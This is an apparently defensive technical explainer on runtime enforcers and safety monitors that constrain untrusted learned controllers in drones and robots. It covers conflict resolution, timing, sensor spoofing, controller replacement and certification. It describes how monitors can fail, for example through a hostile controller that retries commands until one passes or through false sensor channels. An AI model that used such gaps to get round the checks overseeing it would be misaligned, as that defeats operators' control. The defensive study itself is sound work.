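The priority algorithm may pick any shared action, even a poor one. In a variant that de Niz presented in 2017, each enforcer also has a utility function that scores actions. The combined enforcer chooses the shared action with the highest total score. If there is no shared action, it chooses the highest-scoring action that the top enforcer permits.

The fence enforcer might score an action by how far it keeps the drone from the fence, and the separation enforcer by how far it keeps the drone from the other one. If the two conflict and the fence ranks first, the drone would stay inside the fence and keep as far from the other drone as the total score allows, which would be better than dropping separation completely.

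The published definitions do not quite achieve this, however. Andersson and colleagues define an enforcer's utility only for actions that the enforcer permits. In a conflict, the separation enforcer permits none of the remaining actions, so it has no scores for them unless designers extend its utility function. Read literally, the formula also permits only the highest-scoring actions, so the enforcer would replace a harmless command that scored slightly lower. To interfere less, designers can use the scores only to choose replacements.

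### Turning the rules into formulas

Andersson and colleagues write each enforceable set and each set of permitted actions as a logical formula. The variables are the drone's position, its direction, its distance from the other drone and the new direction to command. Every step of the algorithm then becomes a query to the Z3 solver. To check for a shared action, the enforcer fills in the current state, joins the formulas for permitted actions with "and", and uses the solver to search for an action that makes the result true. If there is one, the solver returns it as the replacement. In the example, the solver would search for a speed w with w ≤ 1.42 and w ≥ 1.75, and find none.

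Most of the formula stays the same from one period to the next, so the enforcer keeps the fixed part loaded in the solver. It adds the current state and command for each check and removes them afterward. This made the checks about ten times faster, but their running time remained unpredictable.

The formulas use linear arithmetic, which can't express a braking distance of v²/10 directly. Designers can use a fixed margin for the top speed or approximate the curve with straight lines that never fall below it.

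A requirement written as a formula can still contain mistakes. The slides by Andersson and colleagues give the condition for separation as d + δ ≥ D, where d is the current distance, D the minimum distance and δ the most that d can still shrink once the enforcer acts. The plus sign has to be a minus. With D = 5 m and δ = 0.9 m, the printed version would accept two drones only 4.1 m apart.

### Two drones in a laboratory

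Andersson and colleagues tested the priority algorithm with two small Parrot drones, each flown by a person with a game controller. Eight cameras measured the drones' positions and tilt 120 times a second, and a laptop ran the controllers and enforcers. Both requirements applied in three dimensions.

The researchers activated both enforcers and flew one drone towards the other. Whichever enforcer ranked first, the separation enforcer pushed the second drone away until it reached the fence. When the fence enforcer ranked first, the second drone stopped there and the approaching drone came too close. When the separation enforcer ranked first, the second drone kept going and crossed the fence.

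The slides don't report the number of flights or any distances, so they provide little evidence about reliability. But the result matches what the algorithm predicts, and it shows that the conflict arises in ordinary flying, without a software fault. When the ranking was changed, the drone still broke a requirement, but a different one.

### What to rank first

Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* describes a NASA system for aircraft with several safety monitors. The system ranks hazards by their consequences. A collision in the air could kill people, so it ranks above hitting the ground, which for an unmanned aircraft mainly means loss of property. The system ranks keeping a comfortable distance from other aircraft as a matter of behaviour. A component that NASA calls the Moral Compass applies these rules and determines when safety outranks the mission and when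 human life outranks the vehicle.

The team's flight tests began in May 2017 and included conflicts between monitors. In one test, a small aircraft had to avoid both a no-fly zone and a 600-foot obstacle, and control passed between waypoint following, the geofence and ground-collision avoidance. Skoog's slides report this as an accomplishment but give no measurements.

The consequences of the drone crossing its fence may depend on the side. If a road runs along the eastern side and the other three border empty fields, crossing to the east could be worse than a collision between two small drones, while crossing elsewhere would be better than a collision. The designers can split the fence into two requirements, ranking the eastern side above separation and the other sides below it.

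### When to compute a joint enforceable set

A priority order guarantees only the top requirement. The drone always receives an action the top enforcer permits, so it stays in that enforcer's enforceable set. It meets the lower-ranked requirements only while a shared action exists, and the algorithm does nothing to keep one available. In the example, the hovering drone had a shared action in each of the first six periods, but it was already certain to break one of the two requirements.

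If breaking either requirement is unacceptable, the designers have to compute a joint enforceable set. They use the same elimination as for a single requirement but start with the states that meet both. The result is often smaller than the overlap of the two separate enforceable sets. For control barrier functions, *SafeSpace* (2026) similarly requires every state in the combined set to have at least one available control that satisfies all the constraints. *Verifying Policy Enforcers* (2017) recommends checking compatibility before deployment, because discovering a conflict at run time may be too late.

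The calculation may leave no states. If the other drone can fly anywhere at 5 m/s, it can probably corner the first drone inside the fence eventually. The designers must then assume something about the other drone, such as that it also has an enforcer. In the example, the approaching drone could brake from 3 m/s in 0.9 m and stop exactly 5 m away, so the hovering drone would not have to move.

This assumption also simplifies the calculation. If one action is safe in every state of both separate sets, it keeps the drones in the overlap, so the overlap is a joint enforceable set. Hovering is such an action if both drones can do it and the separate sets leave room for it. Two drones flying straight at each other at full speed each need the same 3 m margin as at the fence, so with the 5 m minimum, they can receive any command while at least 11 m apart. Hovering also gives the temporal enforcer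 a default action that works for both requirements. Without the assumption, hovering would not protect a drone from another that kept approaching.

The form of some requirements guarantees that they are compatible. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, proved this for upper and lower limits on several quantities, such as x and y in the fence, if the controller can influence each quantity independently. Their proof doesn't account for limits on the control inputs, so two sides of the fence could still conflict in a corner. It also requires one control input for each limited quantity. A drone with two horizontal inputs already uses both for x and y, so the proof would not cover an added limit on its distance from another drone.

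### Acting before the conflict

An enforcer can also try to predict a conflict during flight. Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, calculate how close a drone is to having no action that satisfies every constraint. They find the least slack among the constraints for each available acceleration. The joint-feasibility margin is the largest of these values, and if it is negative, no available acceleration satisfies every constraint.

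In one simulated case, a drone had to stay within 500 m of two fixed points while flying away from them at about 20 m/s. It received a command every 0.5 s. With an ordinary safety filter, the margin fell from 12.0 to −0.2 m/s² in a single step, so no command could satisfy both constraints, although the drone could still have satisfied either one alone. An enforcer that acted only when the margin was low would have acted too late. The method by Yang and He therefore considers nine commands, ranging from the filter's own to the one that leaves the most room at the current step, and predicts the margin each would leave at the next step. It chooses the command closest to the filter's own that keeps the predicted margin above a threshold.

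They then simulated four drones that had to stay in communication range while one of them flew to a ship. When the ship was almost as far away as the drones' range allowed, the ordinary filter ran out of permitted commands in all 20 runs, after about 32 s. The new method intervened one to two seconds earlier and completed all 20 runs. When the ship was 10% closer, both methods completed every run, and the new one never changed a command.

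The 20 runs began from slightly different versions of one starting position, so they effectively test a single scenario. Looking one step ahead also guarantees nothing about later steps, as the second round of removals on the small grid showed. The method could make conflicts rarer when a joint enforceable set is too large to compute, but it would still need a priority order for the conflicts it misses.

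### From lidar to sonar

Losing a sensor raises a similar problem, because the machine must move from the enforceable set of one enforcer to that of another. In de Niz's 2022 slides, a vehicle that brakes at 10 m/s² can drive at 20 m/s with its lidar (20 m range) but only at 10 m/s with its sonar (5 m range). If the lidar fails at 20 m/s, a transitioning enforcer brakes the vehicle to 10 m/s before the sonar enforcer takes over.

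The slides don't work out the distances, but they follow from these figures. Slowing from 20 to 10 m/s takes

(20² − 10²)/(2 × 10) = 15 m.

The vehicle covers this distance without a working lidar, but the lidar's last reading showed that the next 20 m were clear. In the worst case, an obstacle stands just beyond that. After 15 m of braking, the obstacle is 5 m away, where the sonar can detect it. The vehicle needs exactly 5 m to stop from 10 m/s, so the handover works but leaves no margin.

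Now suppose braking starts 50 ms after the lidar fails. The vehicle travels another 1 m at full speed, so when it has slowed to 10 m/s the obstacle is only 4 m away. Even if it keeps braking as hard as it can, it hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s.

The remedy is to drive more slowly before anything fails. If v is the initial speed and t the delay, the distance travelled during the delay and the braking to 10 m/s must leave 5 m:

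vt + (v² − 100)/20 ≤ 15.

For t = 0.05 s this becomes v² + v ≤ 400, so v can be at most about 19.5 m/s. The table gives the speed limits for longer delays, calculated from the same example.

| Delay before braking | Extra distance at 20 m/s | Impact speed from 20 m/s | Highest safe initial speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 m | no impact | 20.0 m/s |
| 50 ms | 1 m | 4.5 m/s | 19.5 m/s |
| 100 ms | 2 m | 6.3 m/s | 19.0 m/s |
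| 300 ms | 6 m | 11.0 m/s | 17.2 m/s |

The delay includes the time needed to recognise the failure. If the lidar sends ten scans a second and the enforcer waits for three missing scans, the 300 ms row applies. A lidar that keeps sending false distances might not trigger the handover at all.

The sonar enforcer needs a margin too. If it also takes 50 ms to react, the top speed it allows has to fall from 10 to 9.5 m/s, and the initial speed with the lidar then has to fall to about 19.2 m/s. All these figures assume a stationary obstacle. An oncoming vehicle would use up part of the 20 m while the first vehicle was braking.

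In de Niz's design, the vehicle doesn't depend on untrusted software while it brakes during the handover, because no untrusted guest task runs in the transition mode. The trusted hypertask decides to change modes, and the guest task learns of the change when its next job starts. De Niz's *Mixed-Trust Real-Time Computation* explains that earlier timing models treated a mode change as a simple switch of task parameters and ignored the computation it requires. His team represents the possible sequences of modes as a graph, so that engineers can check whether every task, including the braking task, still meets its deadlines during the change.

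## Checking that the enforcer's measurements can be trusted

The proof that the drone stays inside the fence assumes that the drone's position and speed are measured correctly. If either measurement is wrong, the logical enforcer can follow its rule exactly and still let the drone cross the fence.

In their 2018 flights, de Niz and colleagues avoided this problem by using their laboratory's motion-capture system. A survey drone outdoors has to estimate its position from satellite signals, motion sensors or its own camera images.

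### Half a metre of position error

Suppose the estimate can be off by up to 0.5 m in each direction. A drone that appears to be 3.0 m from the eastern fence may be only 2.5 m away. It can fly another 0.5 m before a hover command arrives and then needs 2.5 m to stop, so it could end up 0.5 m outside the fence. The 2018 formula for the fence margin has no term for this error.

The enforcer can allow for this error by assuming that the drone is as close to the fence as the reading permits. This raises the margin from 3.0 m to 3.5 m and reduces the area in which the controller can send any command from 85% to 82% of the field. An error of up to 5 m would leave 62%. If the margin varies with speed, it must also allow for speed errors. A drone that appears to fly at 2 m/s but is actually flying at 2.5 m/s needs about 0.2 m more to stop. These figures follow from the example.

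The calculation requires a limit that the error never exceeds. "Within 0.5 m for 95% of readings" is not such a limit, because a drone that takes 20 readings a second would exceed it about once a second. The problem is worse when the calculation combines several quantities. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* gives the example of 13 quantities with independent errors, each of which is within its range 95% of the time. All 13 are within range together only 51% of the time.

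### Late, missing and false readings

A late reading describes where the drone used to be. At full speed, a position that is 100 ms old can be wrong by 0.5 m even if the sensor measured it perfectly. Together with the separate 0.5 m position error, this delay increases the margin to 4.0 m. The rule that each command must come from a computation within one period does not prevent old readings, because a reading may already be old when the software fetches it. The sensor therefore has to attach the time of measurement to each reading, and the designers have to count the delay from that time.

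If a reading is missing, the enforcer can predict the drone's position from the last one, but the uncertainty grows by up to 25 cm per period. A simpler response is to treat the missing reading as a missed deadline. The logical enforcer then approves nothing, and the temporal enforcer sends the hover command, which doesn't require a position. This works only if the software detects the missing reading. If the old value stays in memory and is treated as new, the drone will appear stationary while it is still moving.

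A false reading arrives on time and looks normal, but its error exceeds the assumed limit. For example, a faulty receiver might place the drone 30 m from the eastern fence when it is 3 m away. The enforcer would approve full speed east, and the drone would cross the fence 0.6 s later. A plausibility check would catch a sudden jump of 27 m, since the drone can move only 25 cm in a period. But Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) warn in *Secure Safety Filter* that monitoring each sensor's statistics separately fails against a cleverly designed false signal. They recommend comparing the sensors with one another and with the drone's known motion.

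### When a team can replace the controller

Enforcement promises that a team can retrain its controller without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, from September 2026, works out when this promise holds if the enforcer has only uncertain measurements. In each period, the enforcer computes a set of permitted commands. The argument survives a change of controller under three conditions:

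- **No bypass:** the machine carries out the controller's command only if it is in the permitted set, and otherwise a verified fallback takes over. The controller has no other route to the motors and cannot enlarge the set.
- **Setwise soundness:** in each period t, the probability that the permitted set contains any unsafe command at all is at most αₜ, whatever the controller has done before.
- **Design-time certificate:** engineers have shown in advance that safe commands and the fallback together keep the machine within its requirement, except with a small probability η.

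Over T periods, the probability of a violation is then at most

α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η.

This limit does not depend on the controller, so it stays the same if a team replaces the controller mid-flight, even with a hostile one that can read the enforcer's calculations. A worse controller only makes the fallback take over more often.

Setwise soundness is also necessary for any limit on unsafe commands that holds for every controller, because if the permitted set contains even one unsafe command, some controller will choose it. Setwise soundness is not necessary for safety itself, since a command without a safety certificate may still be harmless.

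Under the no-bypass condition, an enforcer must not skip its check when the controller reports high confidence. It also should not take its position estimate from the neural network it supervises, because retraining the network could then change which actions the enforcer permits.

### Testing each command separately

A common way to certify such systems violates the second condition. Engineers test each proposed command separately, perhaps with a learned critic or a simulation, and tune the test to pass at most 5% of unsafe commands. The chance of executing an unsafe command can still exceed 5%, because many planners propose another command after a rejection, or generate several and use one that passes.

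In the paper's counterexample, every available command is unsafe, and the test checks each one using a different noisy measurement. The controller submits the commands in turn until one passes, which even a controller that isn't hostile might do. The probability that an unsafe command gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, with ten commands, and 92% with 50.

These figures assume that the tests' errors are independent. If all the tests fail together, retrying adds no risk. The worst case is that no two tests fail together, and then the ten 5% risks add up to 50%. So the 5% figure alone does not limit the risk from a controller that can retry.

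The remedy is to confine all the uncertainty to the state estimate. The enforcer computes a set of states that contains the true one with high probability, then uses a deterministic calculation to permit only commands that are safe in every state in that set. The probability of a violation is at most Γ + η, where Γ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside the estimated set during the flight.

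This calculation produced the fenced drone's 3.5 m margin. Each position reading is treated as a square with 1 m sides, and a command has to be safe at every point in it. If the true position falls outside the square once in a million readings, Γ could still reach 2.4% for a 20-minute flight, which has 24,000 readings.

The limit on the estimate's error must also hold for every controller. A limit measured on flights with one controller may fail for a replacement that turns more sharply and blurs the camera images. The safety argument still holds after a change of controller only if the limit follows from the sensors and not from how the old controller flew.

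### States that look the same

No enforcer can make up for information that its sensors don't provide. Suppose a command is safe in one state but unsafe in another, and let δ measure how well the observations distinguish the two, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Let β be the probability of refusing the command in the state where it is safe, and α the probability of permitting an unsafe command in the other. The paper proves that

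α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If the readings are the same whether the drone is 2 m or 4 m from the fence, δ is 0. An enforcer that permits full speed in 99% of cases at 4 m must then also permit it in 99% of cases at 2 m, however much computation it uses.

Designers can deal with such states by proving before the flight that the dangerous one cannot occur, permitting only commands that are safe in both, or handing over to the fallback. The design-time certificate must establish that the fallback is also safe in both states.

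### How many false sensors a monitor can tolerate

In October 2026, Al-Eryani asked what a monitor needs if some of its measurements are deliberately false. His example is a mobile phone network in which a learned controller moves load between cells. Some measurements come from users' handsets, which an attacker may own, and others come from counters inside the base stations.

There are three sets of states to distinguish. For the drone, the safe set is everything inside the fence, and the recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can still keep it there. The trigger set is the smallest, and the monitor does not override the learned controller while the drone is within it. This set is small enough to allow for the delay before braking starts.

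A system is observable if a series of measurements determines its state. It is k-sparse observable if it remains observable after any k measurement channels are removed. Al-Eryani proves that a monitor that intervenes only outside the trigger set can guarantee safety against q false channels if and only if the system is 2q-sparse observable. The theorem assumes that measurements have no noise, that the monitor reacts without delay, and that the same channels are false throughout. Its "only if" part also assumes that the untrusted controller can steer the system into the states the monitor cannot distinguish.

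The number is 2q because two different states can both fit the readings if each requires a different group of q channels to be false. When two position sensors disagree, either might be the false one, but if there are three and only one is false, the other two still agree.

However, the monitor needs only enough of the state to determine whether the system is safe. In a simulated ring of six cells, the full condition allowed one false channel. The monitor could tolerate two if the requirement covered only one cell or two cells on opposite sides of the ring, and three if the requirement covered only the total load. Requirements that covered three cells still allowed only one. Similarly, a monitor enforcing a fence would not need to know which way the drone's nose points.

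Channels that an attacker cannot influence can matter even more. When the ring had three such base-station counters, the monitor tolerated false readings on all six handset channels, because the counters alone determined the state. With two counters, it tolerated false readings on only one handset channel.

A designer who fits the model to data can overestimate how many false channels the system tolerates. With a model error of about 0.14%, the usual exact test gave three when the true number was one. The fitted model appeared to distinguish states whose difference would be lost in real measurement noise. Al-Eryani therefore recommends stating how clearly the remaining channels must distinguish the states.

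### Acting on every state that fits

A set-valued monitor tracks every state consistent with the readings and starts the fallback if any of those states lies outside the trigger set. Al-Eryani compared it with other monitors in a simulation that had false measurements but no noise, and counted a deviation above 1 as unsafe.

| Monitor | Largest deviation | Fallback starts |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on one fitting state, chosen by the attacker | 52.9 | never |
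| Ordinary least-squares estimate | 0.77 | step 14 |
| Falls back when the fitting states disagree | 0.23 | step 5 |
| Set-valued | 0.58 | step 13 |
| Set-valued, using an outdated estimate | 18.5 | step 18 |

The set-valued monitor stayed safe and let the learned controller run eight steps longer than the monitor that stopped it at the first disagreement. The version in the last row failed because it estimated the state at the start of a series of measurements and did not calculate how the state had changed since. The least-squares monitor also stayed safe here, but one simulated attack doesn't show that it would stay safe in others.

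If the noise has a known limit v and no more than q channels are false, the set-valued monitor is safe whether or not the system is 2q-sparse observable. Observability determines how often the learned controller gets to run. To leave it alone whenever the deviation is at most τ₀, with a trigger at τ, the system must satisfy

γ ≥ 2v/(τ − τ₀),

where γ measures how strongly the channels respond to a safety-relevant difference after the removal of any 2q of them. An attacker can still force the fallback by driving the system to the trigger boundary, so the method protects safety but not the mission.

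Al-Eryani also tested an attacker who adds real load without falsifying anything. The system stayed safe with two additional sessions per period but not with five. The monitor worked correctly, but the fallback could not remove the load fast enough. A drone might similarly fail to brake against a gust stronger than its designers assumed.

### From phone networks to vehicles

The observability condition comes from the general theory of linear systems, so it also applies to a vehicle that a linear model describes well. The number of sensors needed differs, however. Load moves between neighbouring cells, so one cell's measurements contain information about another. But a drone's speed sensors show only how far it has moved, not where it is. However many speed sensors it has, it needs three independent position sensors to determine its position if one of them may give false readings.

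Tan, Ong and colleagues extended the theory to nonlinear systems in *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025). If at most s sensors give false readings, the true state can be identified when the system is 2s-sparse observable, and narrowed down to a finite set when it is s-sparse observable. They tested this only in simulation, on a simple steered vehicle. With less redundancy, the set can be infinite. According to *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024), the possible states of a linear system can then fill lines or planes.

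*Secure Safety Filter*, by Tan and colleagues, adds evidence from a real drone. Like the fenced drone, it received a command every 50 ms, and it had two measurements of each horizontal position and speed. For every combination of sensors that might be accurate, the filter looks for a state that fits their recent readings to within the noise limit, and it discards the combination if there is none. It then sends the command closest to the controller's that is safe for all remaining states, with an allowance for noise. When some sensor readings were false, the filter kept the drone safe, whereas the drone behaved unsafely without it.

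With only two position measurements, the filter cannot tell which one is false, so it may have to allow for two different positions. Sometimes no command passes the filter's check for both. The proof assumes this never happens, which Tan and colleagues concede is hard to verify. When it happened in their flights, the filter sent a zero-velocity command, which is safe only if the drone has room to stop from every position it might be in.

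### What the 2019 claim covers

The 2019 paper says its framework preserves safety and timing guarantees "even in the presence of malicious attackers", and the Software Engineering Institute repeats this on its project page. The paper's proof justifies the claim for an intruder who tampers with code, data and commands, but not when the enforcer's measurements are false.

| Compromise | Covered? |
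|---|---|
| The controller or the guest operating system sends bad commands | Yes |
| Commands are late, missing or too frequent | Yes |
| Guest software tries to change an enforcer or its timer | Yes, if the hypervisor's isolation holds |
| Guest software gives the enforcer a false position | No |
| A sensor receives a false signal from outside | No |
| The separate flight controller ignores or changes commands | No |

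De Niz and colleagues require five protections, but none covers the path from the sensors. In their example program, the guest task reads the state and passes the same value to the controller and the logical enforcer. All five of their conditions on the commands can hold even if that value is wrong.

The temporal enforcer doesn't use the position, so a false position reading cannot change its hover command. But if such a reading has already led the logical enforcer to let the drone fly too close to the fence, the command comes too late.

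Designers can keep the guest system from changing the position reading by sending it from the sensor to the enforcer through the hypervisor, which already controls the link to the flight controller in the 2019 drone test. This would not help if the sensor itself were wrong. Al-Eryani similarly notes that authentication confirms where a measurement came from, but not that it is correct.

### Margins, sets and independent sensors

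A wider margin is the easiest remedy and suits ordinary errors and delays, which have a known limit. It is a poor defence against false readings, because allowing for a 20 m position error would leave only 13% of the field freely usable, and allowing for 27 m would leave none.

Set-valued estimates use the available sensors better. Suppose one sensor places the drone 20 m from the eastern fence and another places it 8 m away. The enforcer can let the controller continue, because any command is safe at both distances. If the second sensor reports 3 m, the enforcer has to restrict the drone as if it were 3 m from the fence. A broken sensor can therefore interrupt the survey, but it cannot take the drone over the fence as long as the other sensor is right. This takes more computation, because the number of sensor combinations grows quickly with the number of sensors.

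Only additional sensors that fail independently can show which position is correct, so two receivers that use the same satellite signals may count as one. A camera that recognises markers on the ground, or radio beacons at the corners of the field, would be a better second source. Al-Eryani proves that a monitor cannot tolerate any false channels if it reads only messages from the agents it supervises. An enforcer that keeps two drones apart should therefore measure the distance itself and not rely only on the position that the other drone reports.

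For the fenced drone, a reasonable design would use the 3.5 m margin plus an allowance for delay, and two different position sources that reach the enforcer without passing through the guest system. If the sources disagree, the enforcer would permit only commands that are safe at both reported positions, and make the drone hover if there are none. If the disagreement lasts, the drone should land where it is, because flying home requires a reliable position.

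## Testing and certifying a system with enforcers

An assessor must now decide whether the fenced drone, with its two enforcers, protected timer and two position sources, may fly over real ground. Test flights alone can't provide enough evidence. Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation demands stringent safety evidence for any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. Testers who see no failure in n hours can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. Demonstrating a rate of one in a billion would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying day and night. Even a target of one failure in 100,000 hours would take 300,000 hours. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from proofs and calculations, and trials mainly test the assumptions behind them.

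### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor should review the evidence in the order the design work was done, because a flaw in the requirement undermines every proof based on it.

| Evidence | Method | Sign of a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Hazard analysis, then a formula that a program can check | A dangerous state satisfies the formula |
| Enforceable set | Elimination, reachability analysis or a barrier function, with a separate proof of the result | Some state in the set has no action that is certain to keep the machine in it |
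| Enforcer code | Proof that every function preserves an invariant | The proof covers a model, and the real code behaves differently |
| Timing | Worst-case execution times and response-time equations | Someone has entered an average, or the longest measured time, as the worst case |
| Protection | Proof of memory isolation, and attempts to get past the enforcers | A command can reach the motors by a second route |
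| Measurements | Error limits that follow from the sensors, and an independent second source | The error limit comes from flights with a single controller |
| Behaviour in trials | Fault injection | An intervention is late or missing, even if the drone stayed inside the fence |

In a hazard analysis, engineers work out what would happen if each quantity in a system, such as speed or position, were too high, too low, late or missing. SMOF, a method from the French robotics laboratory LAAS-CNRS, starts with this analysis and then searches automatically for safety rules. As *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* explains, the search accepts only rules that are both safe and permissive, meaning that the machine can still do its job. A mobile robot must always be able to reach a state in which it moves, so the search would reject a rule that kept it still. Designers can add their own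 conditions, such as requiring that the fenced drone always be able to reach every point on its survey route. Engineers have applied SMOF to a manufacturing robot, an airport maintenance robot and a robot that feeds livestock.

The numbers in the requirement also need evidence. NASA's Safeguard is a geofence unit that works independently of a drone's autopilot. In *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, its developers, Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues, treat the fence coordinates like an airliner's navigation data. They follow standards that require a record of every change and evidence that nobody has altered a coordinate since its origin. If someone types 110 m instead of 100 m for the eastern fence, all the later proofs still succeed and the drone can fly 10 m too far.

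An assessor should ask which published timing analysis the engineers used, because others besides the CAN bus analysis have been faulty. ANR's *Formal proofs for real-time systems* describes RT-proofs, a French project that began because researchers had recently had to correct an alarming number of unsound timing results. The project uses Coq, a program that checks proofs step by step, to verify the results of such analyses.

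### Proving the enforcer's code

Sagar Chaki and Dionisio de Niz proved that a timing enforcer written in C is correct by stating an invariant and showing that every function in the enforcer preserves it. The example below applies their method to the fenced drone.

Task 2, which sets the drone's height, has a budget of 30 ms in each period. Let u be the processor time that the enforcer has recorded for the task so far. The invariant has two parts: u never exceeds 30 ms, and whenever task 2 is running, a timer will stop it no later than 30 − u after it last started. Four functions can affect this:

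- **New period:** the function sets u to 0 before the task starts.
- **Start or resume:** it sets the timer to 30 − u.
- **Interruption:** it cancels the timer and adds the time the task has just run to u. The timer had not gone off, so the new u is at most 30.
- **Timer expiry:** it sets u to 30 and suspends the task until the next period.

The invariant holds when the system starts, and each function leaves it true if it was true before. By induction, it holds after any sequence of events. The engineers need one proof for each function, no matter how many ways the events can be ordered.

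Suppose a programmer makes the resume function set the timer to 30 instead of 30 − u. If task 1 interrupts task 2 after 20 ms, task 2 can run for another 30 ms and use 50 ms in total. Testers who run task 2 by itself will never notice the error. The proof fails at the resume function, so the programmer knows where to look.

This argument also requires that the functions do not interrupt one another, which is a matter of design, and that no other code can change u, which memory protection provides. The hardware timer must also work, and this needs evidence from the manufacturer or from tests.

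A proof about formulas can also miss errors caused by how a computer stores numbers. Dill and colleagues formally specified Safeguard's main functions and proved many of the core ones correct for real numbers, but the code uses rounded numbers. So they compared the code with the specification on 500 polygons, with 200 test points each. When the code and specification disagreed about whether a point was inside a polygon, the researchers checked that the point was very close to an edge. That distance depends on the number format. Single precision can store a longitude near 100 degrees only in steps of about 0.85 m at the equator, so rounding could add more than 0.4 m to the drone's position error. In double precision, the rounding error is negligible.

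### Proofs written by AI

The case for enforcement depends on nobody being able to verify the controller, but AI-assisted proof has started to change what people can verify. In 2026, AI agents verified the xv6 kernel at about 65 lines a day. At that rate, a driving stack of a million lines would take 42 years, although many agents could work in parallel and the rate will probably rise. Program size is already a weaker reason for leaving a controller unverified than it was in 2019. Engineers might now be able to verify a survey planner of a few thousand lines of ordinary code and do without a logical enforcer.

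Even with faster proof, engineers still lack a theorem to prove about a learned controller. Zheng and colleagues suggest that language models could draft specifications, including the assumptions under which each component works and the properties its output should have. Engineers would then have to check that each draft is consistent, can be satisfied, traces back to a requirement and agrees with how the system behaves. Someone would still have to decide what a correct command is for each camera image. The premise therefore holds for learned controllers. AI-assisted proof does more to raise the standard for the software around them, so an assessor can now reasonably ask for a proof of the enforcer's actual code, where a proof of a simplified model might once have been acceptable.

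The assessor doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a separate program checks every step. The theorem and its assumptions still need careful human reading. Similarly, the European Union's aviation regulator says that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may need no qualification if an independent check fully verifies its output (EASA, 2026).

### A verified stop for a nuclear inspection robot

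*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) combines several of these kinds of evidence for one robot in the UK nuclear sector, a small four-wheeled vehicle that inspects waste stores, where radiation makes human inspection dangerous. Ordinary, unverified navigation software drives it between inspection points. A separate safety system enforces one requirement, that the robot stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm.

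The safety system has two parts. A small program called an agent reads the lidar and requests a stop if any reading is below 5 cm. A second program, the interceptor, sits between the planner and the motors. It passes on the planner's velocity commands until the agent requests a stop, and then sends a velocity of zero instead.

Benjumea and colleagues wrote the requirement in structured English, and a tool translated it into temporal logic. A model checker examined every possible run of the agent and confirmed that whenever the agent believes an obstacle is too close, it eventually believes the robot has stopped. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, to prove that when a stop is requested, the interceptor always changes the next command to zero velocity, and that it passes other commands unchanged.

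The evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. "Eventually" sets no deadline because the model checker could not express one, a limit Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge. The agent's belief is also poor evidence about the robot, because the agent's only rule records "stopped" as soon as the agent has sent the stop signal, even if the wheels are still turning. The test environment printed in the paper gives the agent the belief "stopped" at random but never "too close". If the complete environment never supplies "too close" either, the property is trivially true because its condition never arises. Assessors should always ask to see a run in which the condition occurs.

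The Dafny proof covers a model of the interceptor, but the robot runs a Python program. In the model, only an explicit message can lift a stop, whereas the paper says the Python program resumes once stop requests cease. The model also sends a command only when it receives one from the planner. If the planner hung while the robot was moving, a stop request would change a stored value, but the model would send no command. Temporal enforcers are meant to handle this failure.

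The design is also unsafe if the agent crashes, because no stop requests would arrive and the interceptor would pass on every command. A hypertask is safer here because it acts when a signal is missing.

The rule uses the same 5 cm distance at every speed. A robot that braked as hard as the fenced drone and reacted within 50 ms could stop within 5 cm only if it were moving at 0.5 m/s or less. An assessor would also ask how far the lidar sits from the robot's edge, because a lidar measures distances from itself.

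In a simulated waste store, the robot came too close to obstacles so often that the team had to adjust the planner, and the safety system still stopped it several times afterwards. In the laboratory, the team moved cones and barrels during the mission, and the robot stopped every time it detected one within the threshold. The paper does not report the number of trials. Benjumea and colleagues also warn that a robot that stops next to a hazard may not be safe. Their navigation and safety software shared a lidar, a computer and an unverified operating system, though they intend to separate the two. The case is more useful as a worked example of tracing a requirement through to a running robot than as proof that the robot stops in time.

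### Injecting faults

In fault injection, testers deliberately cause a failure and record how the system responds. De Niz and colleagues did this when they crashed the guest kernel. The fenced drone needs faults of several kinds:

- **Wrong commands:** full speed towards each side and each corner, from the edge of the enforceable set.
- **Wrong timing:** an endless loop, a controller that waits forever for a message, a command that arrives just after the timer expires, and two commands in one period.
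- **Attempts at bypass:** guest software that writes to an enforcer's memory, sends the completion signal without a command, or tries to open the link to the flight controller.
- **Wrong measurements:** positions that freeze, arrive late or shift by several metres, first from one source and then from both.

Where and when a fault occurs matters more than how many faults the testers inject. Suppose the designers used the old margin of 2.75 m and forgot that two outputs can be almost 100 ms apart, so that the drone needs 3.0 m. The strip between the two margins makes up about 1.2% of the field, so if testers hang the controller at random positions, about 99% of their runs will miss it. Even inside the strip, the error shows only if the drone is flying fast towards the fence and the controller hangs just after sending a command early in its period. Testers should therefore use the designers'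 calculation to find the worst state and moment, and start there.

These tests can destroy expensive hardware, and avoiding that loss weakens the tests. Safeguard sends a warning signal first and then a termination signal. It sends the second when the drone's distance from the boundary falls to the farthest it could travel after losing power. For a drone at 5 m/s and a height of 10 m, that distance is about 7 m. In many flights, Dill and colleagues wired the termination signal to a landing command to avoid destroying their vehicles. Those flights could show that Safeguard sends the signal at the right place, but not that a drone without power comes down inside the boundary.

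### What to record

A drone that stays inside the fence in every trial may still have a faulty enforcer, because an unsafe command that the enforcer lets through does no harm if the controller happens to turn the drone away in the next period. Besides counting violations, testers therefore need a second tracking system, such as motion capture, that measures the drone's true position independently of the enforcer's sensors.

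| Measure | How to obtain it | What to expect of the fenced drone |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | Count the times the true position is outside the fence | None |
| Missed interventions | Recheck every command that passed, using the true state | None, as long as all errors are within their limits |
| Unneeded interventions | Recheck every command that an enforcer replaced, using the true state | Some near the fence |
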